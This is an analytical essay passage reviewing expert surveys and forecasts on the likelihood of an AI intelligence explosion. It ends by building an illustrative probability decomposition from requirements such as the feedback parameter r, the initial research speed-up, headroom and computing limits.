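AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, each participant received one of three related questions about an intelligence explosion. Of the survey's 2,778 respondents, 299 answered the question that people usually quote.

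*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the results of a 2016 survey that asked participants how likely they thought the following argument was to be broadly correct. Once AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI will speed up the next, and within five years this could make technology as a whole advance over ten times faster.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
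|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Between 29% and 53% of respondents in the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The exact share is unknown because the middle answer covered everything from 41% to 60%. The Future of Life Institute reports it as 53%, which is slightly too strong because it counts everyone who chose the middle answer. Taking the midpoint of each answer's range gives an average of about 44%, compared with 43% in 2016. With 299 answers, chance alone could move the 53% by about six percentage points either way.

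The wording could bias the answers in either direction. People can agree that a feedback loop *could* make progress ten times faster without expecting that it will. On the other hand, someone who expects AI to improve its own software very quickly could still reject the argument, because it covers all technology, including drugs and aircraft, which need slow physical tests.

Respondents in 2016 also considered what would follow the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of that arrival, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

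AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. This forecast bears more on when an intelligence explosion could begin than on whether one would follow.

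Even this date depends heavily on how AI Impacts phrases the question. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 56 years later, in 2098. The survey team also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies publish less than they used to. Everyone answered before AI systems began to write most of the code at Anthropic.

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon", the tendency of forecasters to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they make a forecast. The answer of 2042, which was 18 years away, fits this pattern, but the 2016 survey's answer of 45 years doesn't. The review also notes that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

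Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but not about what would happen next, when feedback would start to matter most.

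Estimates depend on how a poll defines the event. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 when AI would be able to improve itself recursively with little human help. About 26% said that it already can, another 21% said within two years, and 3% said never. The first group can't have meant an intelligence explosion, because one hasn't happened yet.

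### Forecasting panels and recent warnings

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts and successful forecasters about AI. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario matched reality best. This was widely repeated as a 23% probability of the scenario by 2030, which can be a very different number. If everyone were certain that a quarter of the panel would wrongly choose the rapid scenario, the answer would be about 25% even if the scenario had no chance of happening. Comments under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording.

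Questions about AI's abilities are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Forecasters with strong track records expected this by 2028.

These dates may be too late, since experts have underestimated how quickly AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the experts' forecasts about research could still be right, because doing research takes more than scoring well on tests.

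Warnings became much more urgent in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". The most influential new evidence was a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped.

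Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. If it is right, it makes a large initial speed-up more likely, since AI had not yet taken over all of the research. It is much weaker evidence about *r*, because a twofold speed-up can occur whether or not progress goes on to accelerate.

Other well-informed people give no probability for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, write that automated AI research "might soon trigger" one, without saying how likely that is. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. But he says nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go, and that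 it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

### Putting a probability together

One way to make such a judgement explicit is to split it into parts. Suppose AI systems can do all AI research, and the event is years of progress within months, ending far past the human level. Let us assign a probability to each of four requirements, given that the earlier ones hold:

- *r* is greater than 1: 0.5
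- AI makes research at least five times as fast at the start: 0.7
- headroom is large enough: 0.8
- a shortage of computing power doesn't stop the acceleration: 0.7

The probability that all four hold is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20

These numbers are illustrative, but published work gives some support to the first two. The 0.5 is close to the judgement of Davidson and colleagues that a software explosion is about 50% likely to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models would by itself support a much higher figure, because if we treat it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that *r* is greater than 1 is about 97%. But if half of that *r* came from adding chips, the probability falls to about 43%. For the speed-up, two-thirds of Davidson and Houlden's draws are above five. The 0.7 for computing power has the weakest support, because the available evidence is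 mixed.

Dependence between the requirements can change the answer considerably if we estimate each probability separately, without assuming that the others hold. For example, past progress may have come largely from additional chips. Three requirements would then fail together, because *r* would be lower than it looks, the initial speed-up would be smaller, and computing power would be more likely to hold AI researchers back.

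For example, two worlds might be equally likely. In the favourable one, the four requirements have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, with a product of 0.62. In the unfavourable one, they have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, with a product of 0.03. Each requirement has the same average probability as before, but the probability that all four hold rises from 0.20 to about 0.32. Correlation could raise it to at most 0.5, the probability of the least likely requirement. If the requirements tended to exclude each other, it could be zero.

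### Conjunctive or disjunctive

Kruel asked whether an intelligence explosion is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all be true for it to happen, or disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways. He treated it as conjunctive in his list of five premises. His critics replied that it could happen in many ways.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each give a total of only 11%. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by supposing six stages with even odds at each, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the odds for later stages should be raised. Yudkowsky has called the failure to do this the multiple-stage fallacy. Similarly, if AI research does speed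 up greatly, computing power is probably less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

Listing many possible routes to an intelligence explosion can make one seem too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But nearly all the routes need machines that can do AI research well, so they would tend to fail together, which makes the chance that at least one works lower than 65%.

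An explosion has both structures, because each route has its own requirements. The calculation above covers only the route in which *r* is greater than 1, but a large initial speed-up can be enough when *r* is lower. With a sixteenfold speed-up and an *r* of 0.7, software makes about four years' normal progress in the first six months. If the chance of such a speed-up is 0.25, this second route adds

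0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.07

and the total rises to about 27%. Better chips and automated factories provide a third route. If they have a 15% chance of producing an explosion when software alone does not, the total is about 38%.

These estimates assume that AI systems come to do all AI research and that people let them continue. If each assumption has a probability of 0.8, the 38% falls to 24%. People stopping the research is the kind of obstacle Chalmers had in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons, so the second assumption can't be taken for granted.

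### Which input matters most

Because the four probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the answer. The most important ones are therefore those that reasonable people disagree about most. The next table returns to the first route's 20% and varies one probability at a time across a range that seems defensible.

| Requirement | Range of its probability | Resulting probability of an explosion |
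|---|---|---|
| *r* is greater than 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 8% to 31% |
| Large initial speed-up | 0.4 to 0.9 | 11% to 25% |
| Enough headroom | 0.6 to 0.95 | 15% to 23% |
| Computing power doesn't stop it | 0.2 to 0.9 | 6% to 25% |

The result depends most on *r* and computing power, and better measurements inside AI companies could narrow the uncertainty about both. No single change in the table takes the result below Kruel's 1%. To get that low, someone would have to be nearly certain that one requirement fails, for example by giving the last one a probability of 0.03, or give every requirement a probability of about 0.32. Reaching 50% by this route alone would require a probability of about 0.84 for each.

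A larger search advantage over evolution hardly affects these figures. The initial speed-up compares AI researchers with human researchers, who already search far faster than natural selection. If we learned that engineers are a trillion times faster than evolution instead of a million times, we would have no direct reason to change our estimate of how much AI adds to their work. Even if this made us certain of a large initial speed-up, the probability of the first route would rise only from 20% to 28%. Certainty that *r* is greater than 1 would raise it from 20% to 39%.
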